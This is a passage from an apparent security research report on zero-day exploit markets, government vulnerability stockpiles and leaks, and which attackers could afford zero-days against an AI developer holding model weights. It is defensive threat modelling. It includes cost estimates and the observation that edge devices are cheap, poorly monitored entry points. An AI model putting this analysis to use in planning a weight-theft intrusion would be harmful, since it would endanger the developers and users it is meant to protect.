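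Trenchant kept its code on a network with no connection to the internet. Williams copied it to a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney and later transferred it to his own computer. When Trenchant learned in October 2024 that a foreign broker had one of its components, it put Williams in charge of the internal investigation, and he continued selling. The company fired another employee, who denies leaking anything. Williams confessed in August 2025 after FBI agents confronted him with their evidence.

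Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of stealing trade secrets, and in February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison. The court later ordered him to pay Trenchant and L3Harris $10 million, on top of an earlier $1.3 million, as Zero Day reported. Prosecutors had sought $35 million, based on his own estimate of what losing just two tools had cost the company. The amount the court ordered is still well over twice what the contracts promised him. An exploit developer can sell the same tool to several allied governments, so a leak may cost the developer far more than the thief earns.

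The buyer was Operation Zero, a broker in St Petersburg that advertises the Russian government as a customer. On the day of the sentencing, the US government sanctioned Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies (US Treasury Department, *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network*, 2026). The five included Advance Security Solutions, a separate broker operating in the United Arab Emirates and Uzbekistan, and Special Technology Services, a company Zelenyuk controlled in the Emirates. The State Department said he had set up Special Technology Services to do business in Asia and the Middle East, probably in part to get round sanctions on Russian bank accounts (King & Spalding, *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets*, 2026).

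The State Department also made its first use of a 2023 law against the theft of American trade secrets. The sanctions freeze any assets these brokers have in the United States and generally bar Americans from dealing with them. The sanctions don't stop a researcher elsewhere from selling to the brokers, but they make payment harder.

Operation Zero resold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to the Treasury, as reported in Nextgov's *Treasury sanctions Russian firm* (2026). Williams discovered that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence that he knew or intended that the tools would reach the Russian government. That may be true, but sellers have little control over an exploit after handing it over, so anyone protecting an AI developer can't safely assume that a tool built for the United States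 and its allies will stay with them.

### Sales, offers and asking prices

Published prices are easy to misread because completed sales, brokers' offers and forum advertisements are different kinds of evidence, so the table separates them. The older sales and most of the broker offers come from *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits*, which draws on Miller's paper, the Hacking Team emails, news reports and the brokers' own lists. The Joomla price comes from Positive Technologies' *10 zero-day exploits and attack tools listed for sale* (2026).

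| Kind of price | Date | Target | Amount | Buyer or source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sale | By 2007 | Linux | $50,000 | US agency |
| Sale | 2013 | Adobe Flash, non-exclusive | $45,000 | Hacking Team |
| Sale | 2014 | Windows, exclusive | $95,000 | Hacking Team |
| Sale | 2016 | Unlocking an iPhone 5C | $900,000 | FBI |
| Signed contracts | 2022–2025 | Undisclosed Trenchant tools | About $240,000, $500,000 and $2 million | Operation Zero |
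| Broker offer | November 2015 | iPhone, full chain | $500,000, briefly $1 million | Zerodium |
| Broker offer | January 2019 | Apache or Microsoft web server | $250,000 | Zerodium |
| Broker offer | September 2019 | Android, full chain | $2.5 million | Zerodium |
| Broker offer | September 2023 | iPhone or Android, full chain | Up to $20 million | Operation Zero |
| Broker offer | 2024 | iPhone | $5 million to $7 million | Crowdfense |
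| Broker offer | 2024 | Chrome browser | Up to $3 million | Crowdfense |
| Broker offer | August 2025 | Any smartphone | Up to $20 million | Advance Security Solutions |
| Forum asking price | 2024 | Fortinet remote access | About $30,000, or $60,000 exclusive | Anonymous seller |
| Forum asking price | May 2026 | Joomla website software | $80,000 | Anonymous seller |
| Forum asking price | August 2026 | Corporate equipment | $50,000 to $100,000 or more | BI.ZONE estimate |
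| Vendor bounty | Since late 2025 | Apple devices, full chain | Up to $2 million before bonuses | Apple |
| Contest prize | May 2026 | VMware ESXi | $200,000 | Pwn2Own |

The FBI bought its iPhone exploit from Azimuth Security, one of the two firms that later became Trenchant.

Nevo and colleagues gave a price range of $10,000 to $2.5 million for zero-days in 2024. The top of that range matches Zerodium's 2019 offer for an Android exploit chain, and brokers now advertise several times as much, so the range seems to reflect older prices. Zerodium, which launched its public price list in 2015, appears to have closed in early 2025. SecurityWeek found its social media posts deleted and its website reduced to a page with an encryption key.

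A broker's offer is usually the most it will pay for a perfect exploit. Advertising a huge sum brings publicity and costs nothing unless someone delivers. But the offers can still be some guide to real prices. According to the court papers, Williams's $2 million contract was consistent with a bounty the buyer had publicly advertised. The compilation divides Operation Zero's $20 million offer by the average Williams received for each component, and concludes that the advertised price was 124 times the real one. This is a poor comparison, because the $20 million was for a complete phone chain, while Williams sold components for products that the court papers don't identify. The average also leaves out money he hadn't yet received.

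Forum prices are less reliable. One criminal group opened an exploit shop in July 2026 with prices from $100 to $5,000, but none of its listings identified the flaw or the affected version, or offered proof that the exploit worked, according to CNews' *В даркнете снизилась доля объявлений о продаже ВПО* (2026).

BI.ZONE later looked at zero-day advertisements from January to October 2026 and tried to match them with flaws that became public. CNews' *77% уязвимостей, выставленных на продажу киберпреступниками, так и не получили публичного описания* (2026) reports that BI.ZONE could look for a match in 70 per cent of cases, and that 77 per cent of those still had no public description by November. BI.ZONE treats these as potential flaws that remain secret. Some may be, but a fraudulent advertisement for a flaw that doesn't exist would also have no matching public description. Sellers claimed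 in only a quarter of the advertisements that their exploits worked on current versions of the software.

### What moves a price

Ellis (2026) argues in *What Is a Bug Worth?* that a vulnerability is worth only what a buyer expects to gain from using it. This explains most of the factors that Miller listed nearly twenty years earlier. A flaw is worth more if many people use the product, if the affected feature is on by default, and if the exploit needs no password or action from the victim. It is also worth more if the exploit works every time and on many versions, because an exploit that often crashes its target wastes opportunities and may alert the defender.

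The expected life of a flaw matters just as much. Suppose an exploit is worth $20,000 a month to a buyer and has a 10 per cent chance each month of becoming useless. It will last ten months on average, so the buyer might pay up to about $200,000. If the monthly risk doubles, the average life falls to five months and the value to $100,000. AI tools that find flaws faster could lower prices by raising this risk.

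An exploit is worth more if the flaw it uses was hard to find, both because such flaws are scarcer and because someone else is less likely to find the same one soon, so the exploit should work for longer. Exclusivity also raises the price, since each additional user gives defenders another chance to catch the exploit and report it. BI.ZONE found that criminals, too, charge less for an exploit as they offer it to more buyers.

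Competition between buyers pushes prices up, but a high offer doesn't by itself show which product is safest. In September 2019, Zerodium offered $2.5 million for an Android exploit chain and $2 million for an iPhone chain. Android might have been priced higher because it had become harder to break, or because brokers already had plenty of iPhone exploits.

### Why a firewall is cheaper than a phone

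Phone exploits are expensive partly because taking full control of a phone usually requires a chain of exploits, like the four zero-days used in Operation Triangulation. The developer has to find every flaw and make the exploits work together, and a patch for any one flaw can break the chain. Demand is also very strong, because police forces, intelligence agencies and surveillance vendors all want a tool that works on almost anyone they choose to watch.

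Outsiders can reach a firewall or VPN gateway directly, and a single flaw is sometimes enough to break in. These devices are less useful for tracking an individual, so surveillance vendors have less reason to bid for exploits against them. The buyers are more likely to be criminals or espionage groups that want to enter an organisation's network.

A single buyer's price list gives a fairer comparison of exploits for iPhones and corporate equipment than prices from different sources. In January 2019, Zerodium offered $2 million for an iPhone attack that needed no click, eight times the $250,000 it offered for an attack on a common web server. A web server isn't a firewall, but outsiders can reach both. The gap is much larger between Crowdfense's $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone and BI.ZONE's $50,000 to $100,000 for corporate equipment, with the iPhone price 50 to 140 times as high. But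 this compares a broker's maximum with criminals' asking prices, and BI.ZONE's category also includes exploits for running code remotely or gaining extra privileges on other systems.

TrendAI's *How State-Sponsored Actors Exploit Your Perimeter* (2026) examined an archived price list from the Nvwa Project, a Chinese buyer that was active in 2020 and whose website has since disappeared. Nvwa priced flaws in edge devices well below exploits for endpoints, the phones and computers people use. The list is old, but one buyer set all the prices, so the difference can't come from mixing brokers' prices with criminals' prices.

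The multimillion-dollar prices in the news are a bad guide to the cost of breaking into an AI developer's network. The developer's edge devices may be the cheapest way in for an attacker who wants to use a zero-day, and they are also where a defender is least likely to notice an intrusion. Sellers do offer exploits for this kind of equipment. In *Пока разработчики не знают, хакеры уже торгуются. Внутри рынка 0-day*, Antipov (2026) reports that 7 per cent of the zero-day advertisements BI.ZONE studied were for Fortinet products and 44 per cent were for systems reachable from the internet.

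Working logins to company networks may be cheaper still. Criminals sell them for $500 to $600, or $2,000 to $5,000 and upwards with administrator rights, according to BI.ZONE figures in CNews' *Вышло исследование теневых ресурсов «Threat Zone 2026* (2026). Those prices are for whichever companies the sellers have broken into. A login to a leading AI developer would probably cost much more, and there may be none for sale. An exploit for a popular firewall is more flexible because the buyer can try it on any company that uses the product.

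The purchase price covers only the first step, since the attacker still has to get from the firewall to the weights. The owner of an exploit can use it against many targets, so the cost per target can be lower than the price. If the vendor patches a $50,000 flaw, a well-funded attacker can probably afford another.

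## How do governments build stockpiles of zero-days, and how do stockpiles leak?

A government can buy zero-days, employ people to find them, make companies report flaws, or take exploits from other hackers. Its stockpile is the set of unreported flaws or exploits it holds at a given time. The United States has a written procedure for deciding which flaws to keep secret. China has required companies to report flaws to a ministry since 2021. Parts of the American stockpile have leaked, and hackers working for China, North Korea and Russia have used them.

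### Four ways to acquire zero-days

An agency that finds its own flaws has the most control over who knows about them. Most of the US government's hackers work at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and the CIA has its own team. Agencies have difficulty finding enough people who can do the work. *Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025) compared how the United States and China obtain zero-days and found that China has a much larger domestic supply of skilled people. The United States relies on researchers from other countries. It spends little on training at home, and most of that goes to defence.

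American and Chinese agencies also buy exploits differently. According to DeSombre Bernsen, American agencies favour large contractors and insist on extremely accurate and stealthy exploits from sellers they trust, so they tend to buy a few expensive ones. Middlemen with government connections raise the cost further. Chinese agencies spread their contracts among many firms, sign them faster and pay contractors to do the hacking as well. They also get more use out of each exploit by continuing to attack unpatched systems after the flaw becomes public.

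A government that hires a commercial surveillance vendor benefits from the vendor's stockpile. NSO Group reportedly kept several zero-day exploits at once and switched between them as companies released patches, according to the Atlantic Council's *Hackers using AI just found a ‘zero-day.’ The spyware industry is watching*.

Legal duties to report cost a government much less, because other people do the research. China is the main example.

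Finally, a government can steal exploits or copy them. In January 2021 Google reported that North Korean hackers had posed as security researchers online and sent real researchers files containing malware, which could have given the hackers access to unpublished flaws. A government can also record an attack on its own networks and rebuild the exploit that was used. Allies sometimes share their exploits with each other.

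### How the United States decides what to keep

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is the procedure US agencies follow to decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret. "Equities" is the government's word for the competing interests involved.

The US government set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) in 2010 and kept it classified until 2014, according to Kim Zetter's Zero Day article *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, revealed the VEP after Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known about the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years. ODNI denied the report and cited the VEP to show that the government normally disclosed such flaws. It didn't mention that agencies hadn't followed the process from 2010 to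 2013. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zetter that the NSA had reviewed its own finds during that period without properly involving the other agencies.

The White House released a new charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), in November 2017, after hackers had published some of the NSA's tools. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) described the release as a response to calls for openness after the leak. The charter tells agencies to put the public's interest in cybersecurity first unless they have a "demonstrable" and "overriding" interest in using a flaw.

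Ten parts of the government sit on the review board. They are the CIA, ODNI, the White House budget office, and the departments of Defense, State, Justice, Homeland Security, Treasury, Commerce and Energy. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, also runs the secretariat. Nobody outside the government has a seat. The procedure works as follows:

1. An agency obtains a flaw that is newly discovered and not publicly known. It sends the secretariat a description and recommends disclosing it or keeping it.
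2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day.
3. The other agencies have five business days to say whether the decision would affect their work and whether they agree with the recommendation.
4. If they disagree, their experts discuss the flaw, and the board votes if they still can't reach a consensus. An agency that loses the vote can appeal to the National Security Council.
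5. If the decision is to disclose, the agency normally tells the vendor within seven business days. If the decision is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again every year until someone discloses or fixes it.

The board must reconsider within one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign hackers are using a flaw it has kept secret. The board can also choose an option between disclosure and secrecy, such as warning only certain organisations or restricting how agencies use the flaw.

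The charter gives four groups of criteria. The first covers defense, including how widely people use the product, how much damage an attack could do, how likely others are to find or acquire the flaw, and whether users would install a patch. The second covers the flaw's value for intelligence, law enforcement or military operations, including whether agencies have another way to get the same result. The third and fourth cover possible harm to the government's relations with industry and with other countries.

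The charter doesn't weight these criteria, and some are very hard to assess. Katie Moussouris, who used to work on security strategy at Microsoft, told Zetter that even Microsoft struggles to estimate the risk from a flaw in its own products, because other companies build its code into things like medical devices and banking machines.

An agency doesn't have to submit a flaw for review if it bought the flaw under a non-disclosure agreement or received it from a foreign government under an agreement that restricts disclosure. It must still report the flaw to the board's chair and tell the other members how many flaws it has left out. According to Zetter, a seller would want a non-disclosure agreement when it plans to sell the same zero-day to other customers. The exemption could therefore cover many of the flaws that other buyers already have, which seem like some of the worst ones to leave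 unpatched.

### The 2023 figures

The law requires ODNI to publish annual reports, going back to 2018, on how many flaws the government disclosed through the VEP and how many of those the vendors then patched. Only the report for the 2023 fiscal year has appeared, which Senator Ron Wyden published in January 2025.

The US government disclosed 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023, according to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. Agencies had submitted 29 of them for the first time. The other ten were reconsiderations from earlier years, so the board had previously decided to keep them secret. The office couldn't say how many of the flaws vendors had patched because the intelligence agencies don't collect that information.

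The report is a single page and leaves out the most useful number, how many flaws the government kept. Officials have said that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review, but the published figures can't confirm this and give some reason to doubt it. If 2023 was a typical year and the number of withheld flaws is roughly stable, agencies would have to keep at least ten new flaws a year to replace the ten withheld ones they disclosed. They would then be disclosing at most 29 of every 39 new flaws at first review, or 74 per cent. The official claim could still be true if it counts flaws that agencies disclosed after using them for years, or if 2023 was unusual.

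Only the VEP's duty to report is in law. The rest is policy, which a president can change as long as the administration informs the congressional intelligence committees. The Trump administration promised more offensive hacking when it took office in 2025. Jason Healey, a researcher at Columbia University, told Zetter that he could easily imagine the default changing from disclosing flaws to keeping them.

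There is no public sign that the administration has replaced the VEP, though outsiders can't tell how the board now votes. In September 2026, Healey and Daniel argued in *After the Flood* that AI would soon produce so many flaws that the government would have to change how it decides which to keep.

The government has meanwhile created a separate clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, for flaws found with AI. It stems from the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Gold Eagle began work on 14 July 2026, according to Mondaq's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight*. The Treasury runs it with the Department of War (the renamed Defense Department) and CISA, the civilian cybersecurity agency. According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle checks reports, removes duplicates and passes the flaws to vendors through an existing disclosure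 platform. Its purpose is to get flaws fixed, and companies can choose whether to take part. But the Department of War is also the NSA's parent department, so some companies may want to know who else can read their reports.

### What China's 2021 regulation requires

China's Regulations on the Management of Network Product Security Vulnerabilities took effect on 1 September 2021. They apply to companies that supply hardware or software in China, organisations that run networks there, and anyone who looks for or publishes flaws.

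Suppliers have the main duty. A supplier that learns of a flaw in its product must investigate immediately and report it within two days to a Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) platform. The report must identify the product, model and version, and describe the flaw's technical features and the harm it could cause. The supplier must also fix the flaw promptly, but has no fixed deadline. If the flaw is in a component from another company, the supplier must tell that company immediately.

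The regulation encourages independent researchers to report flaws to the supplier and to several state databases, but doesn't require them to do either. They normally can't publish details before a patch is available, and they can't release tools for exploiting the flaw. They also can't give unpublished details to anyone abroad except the product's supplier.

China's regulation is weaker than the law RAND described, which would require researchers to report flaws to the state first. A researcher in China can still legally go to the vendor first, and the vendor then has two days to report the flaw to the ministry. In practice, the effect is closer to RAND's description, because vendors can rarely produce a patch in two days, so the ministry will usually learn about a flaw while customers are still exposed to it.

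The ministry may also expect more than the written rules require. In November 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the software. According to Chinese press reports, the MIIT then suspended a cybersecurity partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company hadn't informed the ministry promptly. Other companies could reasonably have concluded that they should tell the state at least as soon as they tell the vendor.

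### Do the reports reach China's intelligence services?

The regulation requires the MIIT's platform to pass reports on to a centre under the police ministry and to CNCERT/CC, the national team that responds to computer emergencies. In the Atlantic Council's *Sleight of Hand* (2023), Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that CNCERT/CC shares flaws with partners that include an arm of the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence service, and a security company with a history of supporting military hackers. One of the databases that the regulation encourages researchers to report to also belongs to an MSS office.

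Microsoft's *Digital Defense Report 2022* found that hackers based in China had used more zero-days over the previous year and concluded that this probably reflected the first full year of the new reporting rules. The timing fits, but more investment in hacking or better detection by defenders could also explain the increase. One of Microsoft's examples, a flaw in SolarWinds file-transfer software, became public in July 2021, before the rules took effect.

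An earlier warning sign came in 2017, when the security company Recorded Future studied the vulnerability database run by China's Ministry of State Security. It found that the database normally published flaws faster than its American equivalent, but was unusually slow to publish some that Chinese hackers were exploiting. The database's operators later changed the publication dates of the delayed entries.

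Together, these findings are strong evidence that Chinese intelligence can get the reports and moderate evidence that it uses some of them. But neither *Sleight of Hand* nor Microsoft traced a particular flaw from a mandatory report to an attack.

Flaws from this source also have a short life. The vendor already knows about them and is supposed to be working on a patch, so RAND would class them as reported but unfixed flaws, not zero-days. A hacking team might have a few weeks or months to use one before the patch arrives, and longer against the many customers who are slow to install it. The regulation seems better suited to supplying a steady flow of new flaws than to building a reserve that lasts for years. A researcher who finds a flaw and tells only the intelligence service would be a much better source for a long-term stockpile, because the reporting rules would not bring that flaw to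 the vendor's attention.

### The British process

Britain's procedure is closer to the American one. GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, published an outline of it in 2018. A panel of technical experts considers each flaw first and sends difficult cases to a board that includes other agencies and government departments. The most contentious cases go to a committee led by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, GCHQ's defensive arm. The default is to disclose the flaw. At least every 12 months, officials review each decision to keep one secret.

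The main difference is that the British process has an independent reviewer. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees the use of surveillance powers, reviews how GCHQ runs it, while the US board has no comparable judge. Neither country publishes the number of flaws it holds, so the additional scrutiny in Britain does not make the size of its stockpile any easier to estimate.

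### How large are the stockpiles?

Outsiders have made estimates only for the United States, and these depend on very little data. The table separates counts from estimates.

| Figure | Type | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 39 flaws | Official count | Flaws the US government disclosed through the VEP in fiscal year 2023 |
| $25.1 million | Leaked budget figure | NSA money for covert purchases of flaws in 2013 |
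| About 200 exploits | Count | One supplier's exploits from 2002 to 2016, which RAND studied in 2017 |
| Dozens of zero-days | Estimate | Healey's 2016 estimate of the US stockpile |
| About 70 flaws | Rough calculation | Reviewed flaws the US government might hold, assuming that 2023 was typical |

The Washington Post reported the $25.1 million figure in 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden leaked. That sum would have bought about 250 flaws at $100,000 each, or about 25 at $1 million each. Some purchases add to the stockpile only briefly, because vendors fix the flaws soon after the sale.

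The last figure in the table is ten newly withheld flaws a year multiplied by 6.9 years, the average time before a flaw became public in RAND's 2017 study. It is consistent with Healey's "dozens", but both inputs are uncertain. Ten is a minimum based on a single year, and RAND's average comes from one private supplier whose exploits may have lasted longer or shorter than the NSA's. The calculation also leaves out every flaw that agencies exempted from review.

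No comparable figure exists for China. DeSombre Bernsen's main findings are about how many people and companies can supply exploits and how governments buy from them. A larger pool of suppliers probably means more exploits, but Chinese agencies may also use theirs up faster.

For a target, the kinds of flaws in a stockpile can matter more than the number. A stockpile of 70 flaws could include several ways into phones but none into the VPN gateway a particular company uses.

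### The Shadow Brokers and EternalBlue

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. The first batch included exploits for firewalls from Cisco, Fortinet and other companies. Cisco confirmed that one of the exploits used a flaw Cisco hadn't known about, so the NSA had been holding a zero-day in equipment that protects company networks.

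The most damaging release, in April 2017, included EternalBlue. This exploit attacked Windows file sharing and let its user run code on another machine over the network without a password. Former officials told The Washington Post that the NSA had used it for more than five years. Microsoft had released a patch in March, reportedly after the NSA warned the company, but many organisations hadn't installed it.

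In May 2017 North Korean hackers built EternalBlue into WannaCry, malware that spread by itself and locked the files on more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. It forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. A month later, Russian military intelligence used EternalBlue in NotPetya, an attack on Ukraine that spread around the world and caused an estimated $10 billion of damage. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the loss of such tools was one reason concern about government hoarding was growing when the new VEP charter came out.

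Both attacks used EternalBlue as an n-day. If the reports are right, the NSA's warning gave defenders an extra month. But the agency had kept the flaw secret for years, and it seems to have told Microsoft only once it feared the exploit would become public.

### Vault 7

WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. The source was Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer who had helped write the tools. A court convicted him of the leak in 2022 and in 2024 sentenced him to 40 years in prison for it and other crimes, including possession of child abuse images.

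WikiLeaks held back most of the working exploit code, so Vault 7 did less direct damage than EternalBlue. But Cisco studied the leaked documents and found a vulnerability in more than 300 models of its network switches that could let an attacker take control remotely.

An internal CIA investigation found that the hacking unit had put more effort into building weapons than protecting them. Staff shared administrator passwords, and the unit had no effective controls on portable drives. The investigators estimated that Schulte took between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data. They warned that the CIA might never have noticed the loss if he had given the data to a foreign government instead of WikiLeaks. Public leaks are therefore a poor guide to how often stockpiles are stolen.

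### How a Chinese group got EpMe

An exploit can spread without any public leak, as the Windows exploit EpMe did. The NSA's hackers, whom security companies call the Equation Group, had EpMe by 2013. It let someone who already had limited access to a computer take full control of it. It couldn't break into a machine over the network by itself, so it was one link in an exploit chain.

In 2021 the security company Check Point showed in *The Story of Jian* that APT31, a Chinese group, had made its own version of EpMe in 2014 and used it from at least 2015. The American aerospace company Lockheed Martin caught the Chinese version in use and reported the flaw, and Microsoft patched it in March 2017. APT31 had its copy more than two years before the Shadow Brokers published the original in April 2017.

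Check Point compared the code and found that the two versions shared details that independent discovery couldn't easily explain, which is good evidence that APT31 copied the exploit. How it did so is a guess. Check Point suggested that APT31 might have captured EpMe during an American attack on a Chinese target, found it on another network that both groups were in, or taken it from the NSA's own attack servers.

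In 2019, the American security company Symantec found that another Chinese group had used versions of NSA tools since March 2016, months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought the group had probably rebuilt the tools from network traffic it recorded during an American attack.

### One country's stockpile can arm another

An agency that keeps a flaw secret risks someone else using it before the agency has finished with it. Someone else can discover the same flaw independently, a victim can copy the exploit from an attack, or an employee can take it, as Schulte did and as Williams later did at Trenchant.

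DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can almost never be sure that they alone have a particular capability. Her reasons include secretive sellers, independent discoveries of the same bugs, and exploit chains built from parts that other customers may also have.

A leak can also give a tool to people who could not have developed it themselves. The NSA needed considerable skill to build EternalBlue, but after April 2017 anyone could download it. The Atlantic Council reported in 2026 that criminal groups had obtained two sophisticated packages of iPhone exploits, called Coruna and DarkSword. Someone who wants to steal an AI developer's weights might therefore use an exploit that came from a government with no interest in them.

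## Which attackers can obtain and use zero-days against an AI developer?

Criminal groups and states can both obtain zero-days that would work against an AI developer, but a criminal group can usually bear the loss of only a few, while a leading state can keep replacing them. Amateurs and lone professionals (OC1 and OC2 in RAND's scheme) rarely have one. Besides money, an attacker needs the skill to find a flaw or a seller willing to deal with them, and must accept that each use may expose the exploit.

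### Who used zero-days in 2025

Google's analysts linked 42 of the 90 zero-days they counted in 2025 to a type of attacker. They attributed 18 to commercial surveillance vendors or their customers, 15 to state espionage groups and nine to financially motivated groups, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026). Charrier and colleagues report that at least ten of the 15 state cases involved groups linked to China.

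For the first time, Google attributed more zero-days to surveillance vendors than to state espionage groups. But Clement Lecigne, a Google security engineer, told The Record that most of the vendors his team tracks "primarily sell to nation-states". A government with few exploit developers of its own can therefore pay a vendor for the use of zero-days. The vendors concentrate on phones and browsers, so their products would be more useful against an AI developer's staff than against its servers.

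The vendors may also lead partly because Google counts flaws rather than attacks. Their 18 flaws might make only six exploit chains for phones, whereas an espionage group may need just one flaw to get into a firewall.

The number of zero-days attributed to each country's groups changes a lot from year to year. Google attributed 12 to China-linked groups in 2023, five in 2024 and at least ten in 2025. It attributed five to North Korean groups in 2024 and none in 2025. North Korea probably didn't lose the ability to use zero-days in a single year, so a low count is poor evidence that a state can't use them.

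### What the other 48 could change

Google couldn't attribute 48 of the 90 zero-days (53 per cent). The last column of the table shows each group's lowest possible share, if it was responsible for none of those 48, and its highest, if it was responsible for all of them.

| Type of attacker | Attributed zero-days | Share of the 42 | Possible share of all 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance vendors and their customers | 18 | 43% | 20% to 73% |
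| State espionage groups | 15 | 36% | 17% to 70% |
| Financially motivated groups | 9 | 21% | 10% to 63% |

The extremes are unlikely, but the order could easily change. If state groups used four more of the 48 than the vendors did, they would rank first again.

Undetected zero-days are a bigger problem, because some attackers are much easier to catch than others. Extortion gangs contact their victims to demand money, which prompts an investigation. Espionage groups try to stay hidden, often on edge devices with little monitoring. Charrier and colleagues think surveillance vendors have also become better at avoiding discovery. The 21 per cent figure for financially motivated groups therefore probably overstates their share of all zero-day use, by an unknown amount. It is still solid evidence that criminals had several zero-days in 2025.

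### The CL0P campaign against Oracle software

CL0P is an extortion operation that steals companies' data and threatens to publish it. In late September 2025, people claiming to belong to it began emailing executives at hundreds of organisations. They said they had taken documents from Oracle E-Business Suite, which companies use to manage things like finances and orders.

Attackers used at least one flaw in Oracle E-Business Suite that had no patch at the time. It let anyone who could reach the software over a network run code on it without logging in. Oracle's chief security officer initially suggested that the victims had failed to install patches from July, according to Help Net Security's *Cl0p exploits Oracle E-Business Suite zero-day* (2025). Oracle released a patch for the flaw on 4 October, according to Rapid7's *CVE-2025-61882* (2025).

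Charrier and colleagues found that the attackers had exploited either this flaw or a second Oracle flaw, or both, as early as 9 August, and found suspicious activity from 10 July. The attackers therefore seem to have had a working zero-day for at least eight weeks before the patch, and possibly more than twelve.

Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) says only that the August activity "may constitute" zero-day exploitation, and attributes it to a suspected part of FIN11, the criminal group most associated with the CL0P name. CrowdStrike (2025), another security company, also dates the first known exploitation to 9 August. It was moderately confident about which group was involved but couldn't rule out that several were. It isn't clear whether the attackers found the flaw themselves or bought it.

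Google has seen FIN11 or associated groups use zero-days in four of the last five years. The CL0P campaign shows why a criminal group may be willing to lose an exploit. The attackers used it on many companies within weeks and then revealed the thefts themselves, because they could only get paid by contacting the victims. A spy agency would rather keep the same exploit working for years.

Other criminals are also getting zero-days. In July 2025 a group that overlaps with the Russian gang Evil Corp used one to break into its victims' computers, the first time Google had seen the group use a zero-day this way. At least one other group was exploiting the same flaw at the time. Mandiant reports that at least four groups probably exploited a flaw in SAP's business software before SAP patched it in April 2025. Several groups may have bought these exploits from the same seller or passed them to one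 another.

If an AI developer suffered an attack like CL0P's, the attackers would probably get business records, since the developer would have no reason to store model weights in E-Business Suite. To steal the weights, the attackers would still have to get from there to the servers that hold them.

### What a zero-day costs per operation

The market price of an exploit is a poor guide to who can afford to use it, because states build up their exploits and infrastructure in advance and use them many times. RAND gives $500,000 as an example of what it would cost to buy or develop an exploit that runs code through the Chrome browser. Each additional operation costs a state much less than building the whole capability.

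Suppose an agency pays $2 million for an exploit chain and uses it in 20 operations. The purchase costs $100,000 per operation. If each use has a 5 per cent chance of exposing the chain, and a replacement costs $2 million, replacement adds an expected $100,000 per operation. The total is $200,000 per operation, a tenth of the chain's market price.

That total assumes the agency has no use for the chain after the 20 operations. If it already owns the chain, it has already spent the $2 million, and one more operation costs only the $100,000 in expected replacement. An agency that keeps using and replacing chains indefinitely would also pay about $100,000 per operation, because a chain with a 5 per cent risk per use lasts 20 uses on average.

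A leading AI developer may be more likely than most targets to detect an exploit. If the risk of exposure were 25 per cent, the expected replacement cost would rise to $500,000. The agency could also lose other operations that depend on the same chain, and it might wait months for a replacement. These losses and delays are hard to estimate, but they could easily matter more to the agency than the purchase price.

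The next table compares three prices with the largest budget in each of RAND's classes. The price for a corporate exploit is BI.ZONE's estimate of criminals' asking price.

| Class | Largest budget | Corporate exploit, $50,000 to $100,000 | $2 million chain, bought outright | Shared cost of $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 50 to 100 times the budget | 2,000 times | 200 times |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 5 to 10 times | 200 times | 20 times |
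| OC3 | $1 million | 5% to 10% of the budget | 2 times | 20% |
| OC4 | $10 million | 0.5% to 1% | 20% | 2% |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 0.01% or less | 0.2% | 0.02% |

An exploit also costs little compared with the value of the weights. For a thief who valued the weights at $78 million, the reported cost of training GPT-4, a $200,000 exploit would pay off if it raised the chance of success by about a quarter of a percentage point. A state that spent an entire OC4 budget of $10 million would need about a 13 per cent chance of success to break even. If the weights were worth $200 million, about what Gemini Ultra cost to train, it would need a 5 per cent chance.

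Training cost is only a rough measure of what stolen weights are worth, though. They lose value as better models come out. A criminal may find no buyer, while a state that can't get enough chips to train its own model may value them at far more than the training cost.

### What each class can get and would risk

An OC1 attacker has almost no chance of obtaining a zero-day. Even a cheap one costs many times their budget, and they have neither the skill nor the time to find one themselves. They can download leaked exploits, but vendors have usually patched those flaws by then.

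OC2 attackers are better placed to obtain a zero-day because a capable researcher might find a flaw in a few weeks, perhaps with help from AI tools. But they could sell a good firewall exploit for several times their whole operating budget. Using it on an AI developer means giving up that money for a small chance of reaching the weights, so most would probably do better to sell.

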